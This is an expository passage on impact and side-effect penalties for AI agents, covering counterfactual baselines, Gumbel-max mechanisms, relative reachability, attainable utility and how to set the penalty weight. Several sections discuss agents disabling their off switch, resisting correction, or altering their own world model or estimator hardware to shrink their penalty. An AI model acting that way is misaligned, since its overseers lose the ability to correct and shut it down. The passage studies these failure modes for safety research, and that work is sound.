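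Another solution is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If the vase breaks in 10% of cases both with a passive agent and in the baseline, the difference is zero. Lindner and colleagues recommended this in 2021, when they knew of no penalty that worked this way. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a penalty of this kind on the situations a policy visits.

The table gives the average penalty per run when a difference in the vase adds a penalty of 1. The last agent guards the vase against the visitor but has accidents of its own in 10% of runs, all of them runs in which the visitor would have been careful.

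| What the agent does | Independent draws | Shared randomness | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Guards the vase | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smashes the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Guards it, with accidents of its own | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |

Comparing probabilities cannot detect the last agent's effect, because that agent saves as many vases as it breaks. This may not matter to someone who cares only about the number of broken vases, but if each vase belongs to a different person, some owners have lost a vase that would have been safe. Similarly, if a hospital robot saved ten patients and killed ten others, the death rate would be the same as without the robot. Oberst and Sontag mention that malpractice law depends on the individual case, since a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's breach.

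### Why probabilities don't settle it

Sharing randomness in the real world requires specifying what "the same luck" would have led to under a different action. Suppose the robot plays music, and visitors break the vase 10% of the time with or without it. The music may have no effect, so the same visitors break the vase either way. Or it may startle some visitors into breaking the vase and steady an equal number who would otherwise have broken it. The penalty under shared randomness is 0 in the first case and could be as high as 0.20 in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two cases, because each visit happens only once, with music or without.

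More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, and $q$ the probability given what the agent actually does. As long as $p + q$ is at most 1, the probability that the two futures differ can be anywhere from

$$|p - q| \quad \text{to} \quad p + q.$$

Comparing probabilities always gives the lower end. It is therefore the most lenient penalty that the data allow.

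A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It separates the luck from everything else, and writes the next state as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ stands for all the chance influences at step $t$. Once $u_t$ is known, the function $f$ leaves nothing to chance. The designer works backwards from what happened to the values of $u_t$ that could have produced it, replaces the agent's action with a no-op, and runs $f$ again with the same luck.

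Unfortunately, many different functions $f$ produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose luck is a random number between 0 and 1. We lay the outcomes end to end along that interval, each as long as its probability, and the outcome that occurs is the one the number falls on. If we observed outcome 2, the number lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same number falls on outcome 3 if the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders match every probability in the table, yet each makes a different outcome certain.

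Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative made it less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let $p_j$ be the probability of outcome $j$ under the action taken and $p'_j$ its probability under the alternative. If we observed outcome $i$, the alternative can lead to a different outcome $j$ only if

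$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, this ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. So the alternative would have led to outcome 2 or outcome 4.

They then give a specific mechanism that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model. For each outcome $j$, it draws a random number $g_j$ from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome is whichever $j$ has the largest value of

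$$\log p_j + g_j.$$

This reproduces the probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, the designer keeps only the draws of $g$ that produce the observed outcome, then replaces each $p_j$ with $p'_j$ and finds the largest value again. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 stays the same with probability 77% and changes to outcome 4 with probability 23%.

Oberst and Sontag stress that no data could distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities. Using it is therefore an assumption, and a lenient one for a side-effects penalty. When the only outcomes are a broken vase and an intact one, counterfactual stability means that an action which makes breakage more likely never saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. The probability of a difference is then $|p-q|$, the low end of the range. The robot that guards the vase but has its own accidents again gets a penalty of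 zero.

Describing the outcomes in more detail makes the estimated penalty more accurate. If the model has separate outcomes for a vase that the visitor broke and one that the robot broke, the average penalty for that robot under Gumbel-max rises to about 0.16, close to the true 0.20.

### Bounds instead of a guess

Later work calculates the full range of possible counterfactual probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derived formulas for the highest and lowest values when the environment's transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extended this to transition probabilities estimated from data.

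Such a range can be informative. Suppose the robot brushes past the visitor, which raises the probability of a broken vase from 10% to 50%, and the vase breaks. The probability that it would have broken anyway is at most $0.1/0.5$, or 20%, whatever the mechanism, so the robot very probably caused the damage. But in the music example, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%. Lally and colleagues narrow their ranges by assuming counterfactual stability and that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual future. Without these assumptions, they say, the bounds tend to be loose or useless.

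In one test, they used recorded runs of a suboptimal policy to estimate how much reward an optimal policy would have earned in a grid world. The true average was 333.

| Knowledge of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
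| Exact | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but even exact probabilities leave a gap of 138, which comes entirely from not knowing the mechanism.

Guessing the mechanism can lead to much worse answers. Lally and colleagues also looked for changes to an agent's past actions that would have led to a better result, and scored each set of changes under the least favorable mechanism. In the same grid world, changes found by assuming Gumbel-max scored 227 on average, while those based on the bounds scored 283. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the scores were −4.8 and 34.6, respectively.

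None of this was a penalty on side effects. A designer who used the bounds to build one would still have to choose a value within them. Choosing the largest difference the bounds allow penalizes the agent for other people's accidents, while choosing the smallest leaves some of the damage it caused unpenalized.

### When the baseline contains a language model

Sometimes the unrealized future depends on what a language model would have written, because the default policy is an earlier version of the model or because other agents in the environment are language models. These models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. The Gumbel-max method therefore applies directly, and here the designer may control the sampler and know the noise.

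*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) has two models generate text using the same random noise, so that chance accounts for less of the difference between their texts. Designers could compare an agent with its weaker predecessor this way. If nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise consistent with an existing text and reuses it to generate a counterfactual version. The method can also adjust how closely the new text resembles the original.

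Shared noise can preserve an option's number instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, shared noise would make option 2 more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal. The paper's method instead carries over a description of the choice, such as whether it was cautious, and then looks for actions in the new scene that fit. Someone has to choose that description or have another language model propose it.

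In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to shared noise on principle. If a model's choices are truly random, we can't learn from its answer to one prompt how it would have answered another, so we should simply run it on the other prompt. Beckers argues that Gumbel-max adds a preference for counterfactual answers close to the actual one. This preference is useful for some purposes but gets in the way of others, such as finding a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

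Fresh draws bring back the 18% problem only in some cases. Under Beckers's proposed rule, an event keeps its actual outcome if all its direct causes are the same in both futures, so an agent that does nothing gets no penalty for the visitor's accidents. If the agent raises an arm, the result depends on how the designer has modeled the causes. If the visitor's steps depend only on the visitor, they stay the same. But if the whole next state of the room is a single variable that depends on the agent's action, raising an arm triggers a fresh draw for the visitor too, and the 18% problem returns.

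### The breakfast that swings an election

The visitor's steps do depend slightly on the agent's arm, which moves the air and draws the visitor's attention. This usually doesn't matter, but in chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny differences grow until the two futures have little in common.

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. With shared randomness, the AI gets the full penalty for changing the result, because everything else stays fixed and the apricots decide the election. They think the breakfast should count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung an election that close. They therefore ask which changes someone could have predicted. If Alice's chance of winning is 50% without the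 AI and 50.1% with the apricots, the difference is 0.001. If the AI rigs the vote and raises her chance to 99%, the difference is 0.49.

Naiff and Goel want a penalty to cover only impact that the agent can predict. They note that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay someone's conception by seconds and so change who is born, yet nobody would call these changes side effects.

Probabilities of complete worlds are no use here, because two futures that differ in the position of one atom are different worlds. Given $X$, the event that the AI's start signal gets through, worlds in which the AI stays off have probability zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which means describing the world by a limited list of features and ignoring the rest. Their list is still enormous, with millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing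 numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Let $V_w$ be the values of all these variables in world $w$. The penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The variables are chosen to be largely unrelated to one another. An AI that tried to gain great power would presumably disturb some of them along the way. The penalty is meant to deter it at that stage, because once in control it could set the variables to any values it liked. The AI only estimates the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure them. The list must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity use, though the whole country's use may be acceptable.

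Taken literally, the formula has the weakness that the penalty becomes large only when the AI makes one particular combination of variables likely. Suppose there are 20 variables, each equally likely to be high or low and independent of the others. Each complete combination has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that permanently fixes one variable only doubles the probability of half the combinations, so $R$ is still about one in a million. Even if it fixes ten variables, $R$ is only about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work. One candidate is half the sum of all the differences, which is 0.5 when the AI fixes a single variable. With billions of variables, however, many tiny shifts could add up to a large total.

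The standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_w P(w \mid \neg X) \, \log \frac{P(w \mid \neg X)}{P(w \mid X)}.$$

Armstrong and Levinstein reject this measure because a world in which the AI stays off has a positive probability given $\neg X$ and zero probability given $X$. The fraction's denominator is then zero, and the sum is infinite. Reversing the two distributions doesn't help, since worlds in which the AI is on cause the same problem. The penalty would be infinite whatever the AI did, so it couldn't discourage any particular action.

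Coarse-graining removes the infinity only if every combination of variables that can occur without the AI can also occur with it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measures that can't become infinite, but leave open whether they would work.

Another proposal is to compare probabilities by how easily the AI's effects could be detected. A very well-informed observer receives random pieces of data about the world some decades later and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. A small sample would be enough if the AI had reorganized the world, because it would have left traces everywhere, but the observer might need nearly all the data if the AI had changed little. The penalty would have to be large when the sample needed is small.

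### Good predictions can lead to doing nothing

If the penalty covers only predictable effects, it depends on how well the agent predicts. Suppose an agent is about to move a chair and forecasts a 30% chance of rain in three weeks whether or not it moves the chair. The difference between the two forecasts is zero. With a far better weather model, the agent could trace the disturbed air and predict rain if it moves the same chair and no rain if it doesn't. The difference would then be 1, the largest possible.

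For such an agent, almost any action has large predictable effects. Lindner and colleagues conclude that it will do nothing unless the penalty weight is very low, and a very low weight may fail to prevent real damage. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. The agent can still do its job in an environment that reacts strongly only to atypical actions, but not in one that also reacts strongly to ordinary movement.

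Coarse features help only partly, because chaotic effects show up even in a feature as coarse as rain. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are.

Armstrong and Levinstein observe that an AI's limitations make the approach easier, because an AI that can't predict an event assigns it similar probabilities whether or not the AI is present. But deliberately limiting the agent's foresight is a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the agent needs to foresee harmful consequences to avoid them.

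A designer could let the agent plan with its best model and compute the penalty with a cruder one. The agent could then move the chair without being penalized for the effect on the weather. But it could also cause the rain it wanted by choosing which chair to move, and the cruder model would treat that rain as chance.

### Letting the agent compute its own baseline

In most of these proposals, the agent itself predicts what would have happened without it. Naiff and Goel point out that the baseline and the deviation from it then both come from the agent's own model of the world, so the agent has an incentive to change that model. Suppose the penalty compares probabilities, and the robot believes that visitors break the vase 10% of the time. The penalty for breaking the vase is then $0.9\beta$. If the robot came to believe that visitors break the vase 95% of the time, the penalty would fall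 to $0.05\beta$, and the short route through the vase might be worth taking.

Naiff and Goel think that this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a convenient belief about the baseline also removes an obstacle to the agent's goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar concern about an AI that can modify itself. If the designers define the AI's probability estimates as whatever a particular piece of hardware produces, the AI can satisfy the penalty by altering the hardware. Changing how the data are processed before they reach the estimator might have the same effect. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions kept the commitment.

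Unintentional modeling errors can have similar results. The sepsis policy came from the same flawed model that Oberst and Sontag used to evaluate it, so the search for a policy favored treatments whose benefits the model overestimated. An agent that uses the same model to plan and to compute its penalty will likewise tend to choose actions whose side effects the model underestimates. Oberst and Sontag's remedy was to have doctors compare individual predictions with patients' full charts, which contain information missing from the model.

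If a separate model that the agent can't change predicts the baseline, the agent loses its most direct way to get a convenient one. The designer can test this model by making the agent do nothing in some randomly chosen runs, because the baseline future then actually happens. Those runs would show whether visitors break the vase 10% or 95% of the time, but not which of the vases the robot broke would have survived. The designer would still have to assume a mechanism to answer that.

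## Measuring and weighing the difference

After choosing a baseline, the designer still has to choose the deviation measure $d$ and the penalty weight $\beta$. A poor choice of either can undo the benefit of a good baseline.

### Adding up features

The simplest measure adds up the differences between features:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_j w_j \, |x_j(s_t) - x_j(s'_t)|.$$

Here $x_j(s)$ is the value of feature $j$ in state $s$, such as the position of a chair, and $w_j$ is the weight the designer gives that feature. The result depends heavily on how the designer encodes the features. Suppose all the weights are 1, a vase counts as 1 when whole and 0 when broken, and a robot can either break the vase or push a chair two meters aside. Moving the chair counts twice as much as breaking the vase if its position is in meters, and two thousand times as much if it is in millimeters.

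Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may be constant or constantly changing depending on the representation. A feature for the switch stays "on" all day, while a feature for the angle of the blades changes many times a second. A do-nothing baseline helps until the agent touches the fan, because the fan spins in the baseline too. If a robot stops the fan briefly to dust it, the switch soon matches the baseline again, but the blades stay at a different angle from the baseline's for as long as the fan runs, so the robot keeps incurring a penalty for a difference nobody cares about.

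Armstrong and Levinstein can define each feature roughly because they use so many. For example, they could define the value of the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI could still compare the noise with and without the AI present. This approach suits a system meant to leave the whole world nearly untouched, but for a household robot, someone still has to decide how much a vase matters relative to a chair.

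### Counting lost options

An alternative is to look at what the agent could still do from each state. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix the unreachability penalty, which is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. It averages, over all the states in the environment, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big).$$

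$R(x;y)$ is again the reachability of $y$ from $x$, and the sum runs over all $N$ states $y$. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to the sum. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state where the box is anywhere else, and pushing it to the right cuts off fewer. The agent took the longer, safer route with every baseline tested.

This also mostly solves the problem with the fan. From any angle, the blades reach every other angle within a fraction of a second, so a small lag makes almost nothing harder to reach.

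Attainable utility, the measure in Turner's *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with goals. The designer picks a set $G$ of reward functions that have nothing to do with the current task, and averages how much the agent's prospects on each have changed:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} |V_g(s'_t) - V_g(s_t)|.$$

$V_g(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state $s$ if $g$ were its only goal. If there is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, this is close to relative reachability. Armstrong and Levinstein had similarly suggested taking a large set of utility functions and checking that knowing whether the AI is on makes little expected difference to any of them.

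The goals don't have to be good ones. Turner and colleagues argue that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others. For example, paint spilled on a factory floor gets in the way of many different jobs, probably including the one the designer really had in mind. In their grid worlds, they gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal, and found that five such goals were enough to discourage side effects without anyone telling the agent what a side effect was.

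The number of goals also affects how much computation is needed. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. Ten vases, each intact or broken, have 1,024 possible states and about a million pairs, and twenty vases have about a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs one value function per goal regardless of the number of states, though each function gets harder to learn as that number grows.

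### What the next vase costs

The vases also show how the measures treat repeated damage. Suppose there are $n$ of them, all intact in the baseline, and the agent can break any vase but mend none. We ignore the agent's own position and use undiscounted reachability. From the baseline, the agent could reach all $2^n$ combinations. After it has broken $k$ vases, only the combinations of the remaining $n-k$ are left, so the relative reachability penalty is

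$$\frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

For attainable utility, let there be one goal per vase, worth 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. Breaking $k$ vases then changes $k$ of the $n$ values by 1, and the penalty is $k/n$. With ten vases, the totals are:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
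| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

According to a description published by the Future of Life Institute, the relative reachability penalty increases because each irreversible action cuts off more states. Each broken vase does add to the penalty, but only half as much as the one before. Suppose $\beta$ is 10, the robot's job is to destroy four faulty vases, and breaking any of the other six would save it time worth half a point. The fifth vase adds a penalty of $10 \times 2^{-5}$, or about 0.31 points, and later ones add less, so the robot breaks all six. Under unreachability, those six would have added no penalty, so relative reachability has the omelette problem in a milder form.

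Under attainable utility, the penalty for breaking each vase is 1 point, so the robot spares the other six. But if the room held a hundred vases and the designer added a goal for each, the penalty would be only 0.1 points per vase, and the robot would break them. The designer therefore has to raise $\beta$ as the list of goals grows. Turner and colleagues' own version divides the penalty by the total value the agent could still attain by doing nothing. This makes the penalty rise with each vase broken, reversing the pattern in relative reachability. With ten vases, the penalty for the first is a tenth of the weight, for the second a ninth, and for the last the full weight.

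These numbers also depend on how the designer describes the vases. If the description distinguishes nine ways for a vase to be broken, each vase has ten possible conditions, and breaking one rules out nine tenths of all combinations. This finer description raises the relative reachability penalty for breaking a single vase from 0.5 to 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about reaching some states much more than others. They also point out that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to get back to a state but not for other drawbacks of getting there, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would drastically reduce the agent's reward.

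### Rewarding the ability to do the next job

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that lost options matter because somebody may later want the agent to do another job in the same place. If the agent has broken a vase, for example, it can't put flowers in it. They reward the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, instead of penalizing it for lost options. Each task is to reach a particular state.

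A reward for future ability alone would give the agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, so they added a baseline. Imagine that a second agent has followed the default policy since the start, and that both agents now set off toward the goal of future task $i$. Ours needs $n_i$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'_i$. Whoever arrives first waits for the other, and the task pays only when both are there. In a deterministic world, where nothing depends on chance, the reward is

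$$r_{aux}(s_t, s'_t) = \beta D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, which is set to be the same for all tasks. $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, to reflect the chance that the next task begins now. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, $n'_i$ is infinite and the task gives no reward, whatever our agent does. The diner eats the sushi in the default future, so tasks involving the sushi give no reward.

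Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the larger number of steps gives the smaller reward, so $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ equals $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The same task contributes $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$ to discounted relative reachability, and we can rewrite that as

$$\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}).$$

The penalty and the reward therefore always add up to $\gamma^{n'}$. The agent can't influence $n'$, since the reference agent parted from it at the start, so anything that lowers the penalty raises the reward by the same amount. Here is a task that takes the reference agent three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

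| Steps our agent needs | Future-task reward | Relative reachability penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Can't reach it | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The match fails when chance is involved. Suppose a future task is to open an old safe whose lock opens on the first try half of the time and otherwise jams for good. The two agents have separate luck, so both open the safe in a quarter of cases. If our agent oils the lock during its current task so that it always opens for our agent, both succeed in half of cases, and the expected reward doubles. Relative reachability is zero with or without the oil. The reward therefore encourages a change that has nothing to do with the current task, which is interference by Krakovna and colleagues' definition. Their proof that the method avoids interference covers only deterministic worlds.

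Another test of the reward used a puzzle where the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. Coins disappear when the agent takes them, so the task can't be done reversibly. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility pushed both into places they couldn't leave, as did an agent with no extra reward. An agent using exact future-task values left both boxes movable, and one using a neural network to estimate those values left an average of about half a box stuck per episode. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The network version left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

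### Losses or all changes

Relative reachability counts only losses, and attainable utility counts gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice is separate from the rest of the measure. Both measures have the form

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $x$ runs over states or goals and $w_x$ is a weight. The designer can use $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps only losses, or $f(z) = |z|$, which keeps all change, with either kind of $x$.

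Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses so that an agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown, even though it seems harmless for an agent to become better able to do what people want. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, so every goal is worth 0 to it in the baseline. If it disables the switch, a typical goal is worth 1. The difference, $0 - 1$, is negative, so a penalty on losses is zero and a penalty on all change is 1.

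| What the agent does | Only losses count | All changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase | penalty | penalty |
| Repairs a bridge that would have stayed broken | none | penalty |
| Disables its off switch | none | penalty |
| Switches itself off when it would have stayed on | penalty | penalty |

The last two rows of the right-hand column describe the agent Turner and colleagues wanted, one that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to bring it about. In their test, the agent couldn't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone. The version that counted all changes, with a nine-step prediction of delayed effects, gave up the goal. The version that counted only losses disabled the switch, which matches Krakovna and colleagues' results. But that pattern depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it didn't hold in another grid world, where an interrupted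 agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

As the second row shows, an agent penalized for every gain has less reason to make improvements people would welcome. Counting gains can also bring back offsetting, because a vase rescued from the conveyor belt is a gain over the inaction baseline. I think the case for counting all changes is good when the agent might resist shutdown, and weak for a robot that can't reach its own switch.

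### A large change can be harmless

Neither version measures harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its rate of production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant isn't running. Several reactions make the product, and some release harmless gases such as oxygen while others release poison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reaction earns 10 points, and that one releases 5 tonnes of oxygen while the other releases 1 tonne of poison. The scores are $10 - 5\beta$ and $10 - \beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the AI has no preference between the reactions. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 10, it does best with the poison, and above 10 it shuts down the plant. The penalty makes matters worse here, and no penalty weight makes the AI prefer the oxygen reaction. Lindner and colleagues add that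 if the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, it should do so, but a penalty on impact would discourage this.

The reply is that attainable utility doesn't have to measure mass. If the goals include keeping fish alive in the river and keeping the air safe to breathe, the poison reduces their values a great deal and the oxygen hardly at all. Lindner and colleagues accept this but object that someone then has to write value functions that roughly capture what people care about in every state the plant might reach. Much the same difficulty made a general penalty attractive, and the designer may again leave something out.

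Turner and colleagues hope for a middle way, taking the goals from the agent's earlier jobs. An agent that has learned to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets already has a value function for each. On a more ambitious job, a penalty based on these functions would cover anything that affects vases, cleanliness or the widget machines, without anyone having to list possible accidents. This seems plausible for a factory. But none of those jobs would teach the agent about fish, and random goals would presumably not distinguish poison from oxygen either, unless the poison also limited what the agent could do.

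### Finding a weight

Researchers have mostly set $\beta$ by trial and error. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score for what the designer really wanted, which nobody has outside an experiment. Their 2020 rule requires less information. It sets $\beta$ to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task.

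That rule works for the robot with the box and the vase, which goes around the vase for any $\beta$ between 1 and 9. In general, suppose a careful plan earns $u_1$ with deviation $d_1$, and a careless one earns more, $u_2$, with a larger deviation $d_2$. The agent prefers the careful plan both to the careless one and to doing nothing when

$$\frac{u_2 - u_1}{d_2 - d_1} < \beta < \frac{u_1}{d_1}.$$

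With the 8-point detour, the lower limit is 8 and the upper limit is 2, so no weight works. The 2020 rule would still return a weight of just under 5, and the robot would break the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious procedure of starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the range where the AI is both useful and safe may be very narrow. The designer might spend a million steps in the range where nothing happens, then skip the safe range in a single step and land in the dangerous one. They also think that in many cases there may be no range that is both useful and safe. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning about skipping the safe range for any search with a fixed step size.

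Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, works out when the search is safe. Let utility run from 0 to 1, and let $D$ be the largest deviation of any reasonable plan worth considering. Suppose every catastrophic plan has a deviation of at least $10D$, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. Then:

1. At $\beta = 0.3/D$, the best reasonable plan loses at most 0.3 to the penalty, so it still does at least as well as the worst reasonable plan would with no penalty. The agent chooses something reasonable.
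2. A catastrophic plan loses at least $10D\beta$ and can gain at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until $\beta$ falls to $0.1/D$.

The safe range therefore spans at least a factor of three. A designer who halves $\beta$ each time can't skip it, but one who subtracts a fixed amount might. The starting weight also has to be high enough, and TurnTrout suggests one at which making a single paperclip would use up all the available utility.

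This answers the worry about narrow ranges, but the answer depends entirely on the factor of ten, which has to come from the deviation measure. In the chemical plant, the poison has the smaller deviation. TurnTrout concedes that the estimate of the factor will be informal.

For attainable utility with Turner and colleagues' scaling, the upper limit on a usable weight is known in some worlds. Reaching the goal in their grid worlds earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal and received a penalty equal to the full weight. With a weight above 1, finishing the task was a net loss, and the agent never did it. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that the original method has no principled way to choose the weight, and they instead adjust it while a language-model agent is working.

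### A price or a budget

Amodei and colleagues suggest another possibility, giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Lindner and colleagues explain how this budget relates to the penalty. The weight $\beta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of deviation at which the agent would choose to deviate exactly as much as the budget allows.

If the robot may change no features, it earns 0 points. If it may change one, it can take the long way around to move the box and earn 9. If it may change two, it can go through the vase and earn 10. The first change therefore adds 9 points and the second adds 1. With a penalty between 1 and 9 points per change, the robot makes one change, just as it would with a limit of one.

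When the detour loses the robot 8 points, the first change is worth 2 points and the second is worth 8. A budget of one change still makes the robot go around the vase, but no penalty per change does. TurnTrout proves more generally that any plan an agent would choose under some penalty per change is also one it would choose under some budget, but not the other way around.

A budget has its own weakness, because the agent gains nothing by staying well within it. Given a budget of two, the robot breaks the vase to gain a single point, but it wouldn't do so under a penalty of 5. TurnTrout prefers a penalty partly because catastrophic plans tend to become attractive later than they would under a budget as the designer loosens the restriction. A commenter, Donald Hobson, favored a budget, since a plan with enormous impact and even more enormous utility could outweigh any penalty. TurnTrout replied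 that utility in the post can't exceed 1.

### A goal that arrives late

Turner and colleagues had said loosely that $\beta$ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more exact account, in which the designer knows the true reward and will tell the agent at some later time. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each possible reward is. The paper compares the agent to an Uber driver with no passenger yet, who waits where many likely passengers would be easy to reach.

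Suppose that at every step there is a probability $p$ that the agent learns the true reward. They prove that before it does, it should act as if its reward in state $s_i$ were

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\; \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}_i)\big] - V^*_R(s_i) \Big],$$

with future rewards discounted by $(1-p)\gamma$. $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible rewards and takes the place of the task reward. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ if $R$ turned out to be the true reward, and $s^{\varnothing}_i$ is the state at step $i$ under a default policy. The outer average is over the possible rewards $R$.

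The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is in the place of $\beta$. If the designer expects to correct the agent after 100 steps on average, $p$ is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.01. For 10 steps it is 0.11, and for 2 steps it is 1. An agent that expects to learn its real goal soon should care more about keeping its options open and less about its current best guess. (Even a small weight can count for a lot, because $V^*_R$ adds up rewards over the whole future.)

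The formula works only partly like a side-effects penalty with an inaction baseline, although it looks like one. The agent's actions don't affect $s^{\varnothing}_i$, so the baseline term changes every policy's score by the same amount, and the agent behaves the same way whatever the default policy is. The formula also has no $\max$ or absolute value, so a gain in ability raises the score as much as an equal loss lowers it. If one possible goal involves sushi, the agent has a reason to take the diner's dish.

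The model also assumes that the designer's message arrives whatever the agent does. The 2022 paper warns that, in practice, an agent that values its own abilities might resist correction. Its theorems support penalizing lost options when the true goal is still unknown. They don't determine which baseline to use or whether to count gains, choices the paper calls "more of an art than a science". The paper also doesn't derive any existing penalty as a solution to the problem.

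In two grid worlds, Turner and colleagues compared an agent with an attainable utility penalty to one without. They corrected both agents after ten steps and scored them on 1,000 random rewards. In the box world, the penalized agent did better on 780 of them. In the other world, where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on 493, about what chance would produce, and the researchers weren't sure why. When the true reward was to reach the goal without the side effect, the penalized agent did far better in both worlds. When they reversed that reward to make the side effect desirable, the penalized agent did only slightly worse than the unpenalized one.

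They also tried a penalty without the absolute value, which rewards the agent for losing abilities. In principle, that could encourage it to break things. In these two worlds, both forms of the penalty led to exactly the same behavior before the correction, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

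## Attributing a change that has several causes

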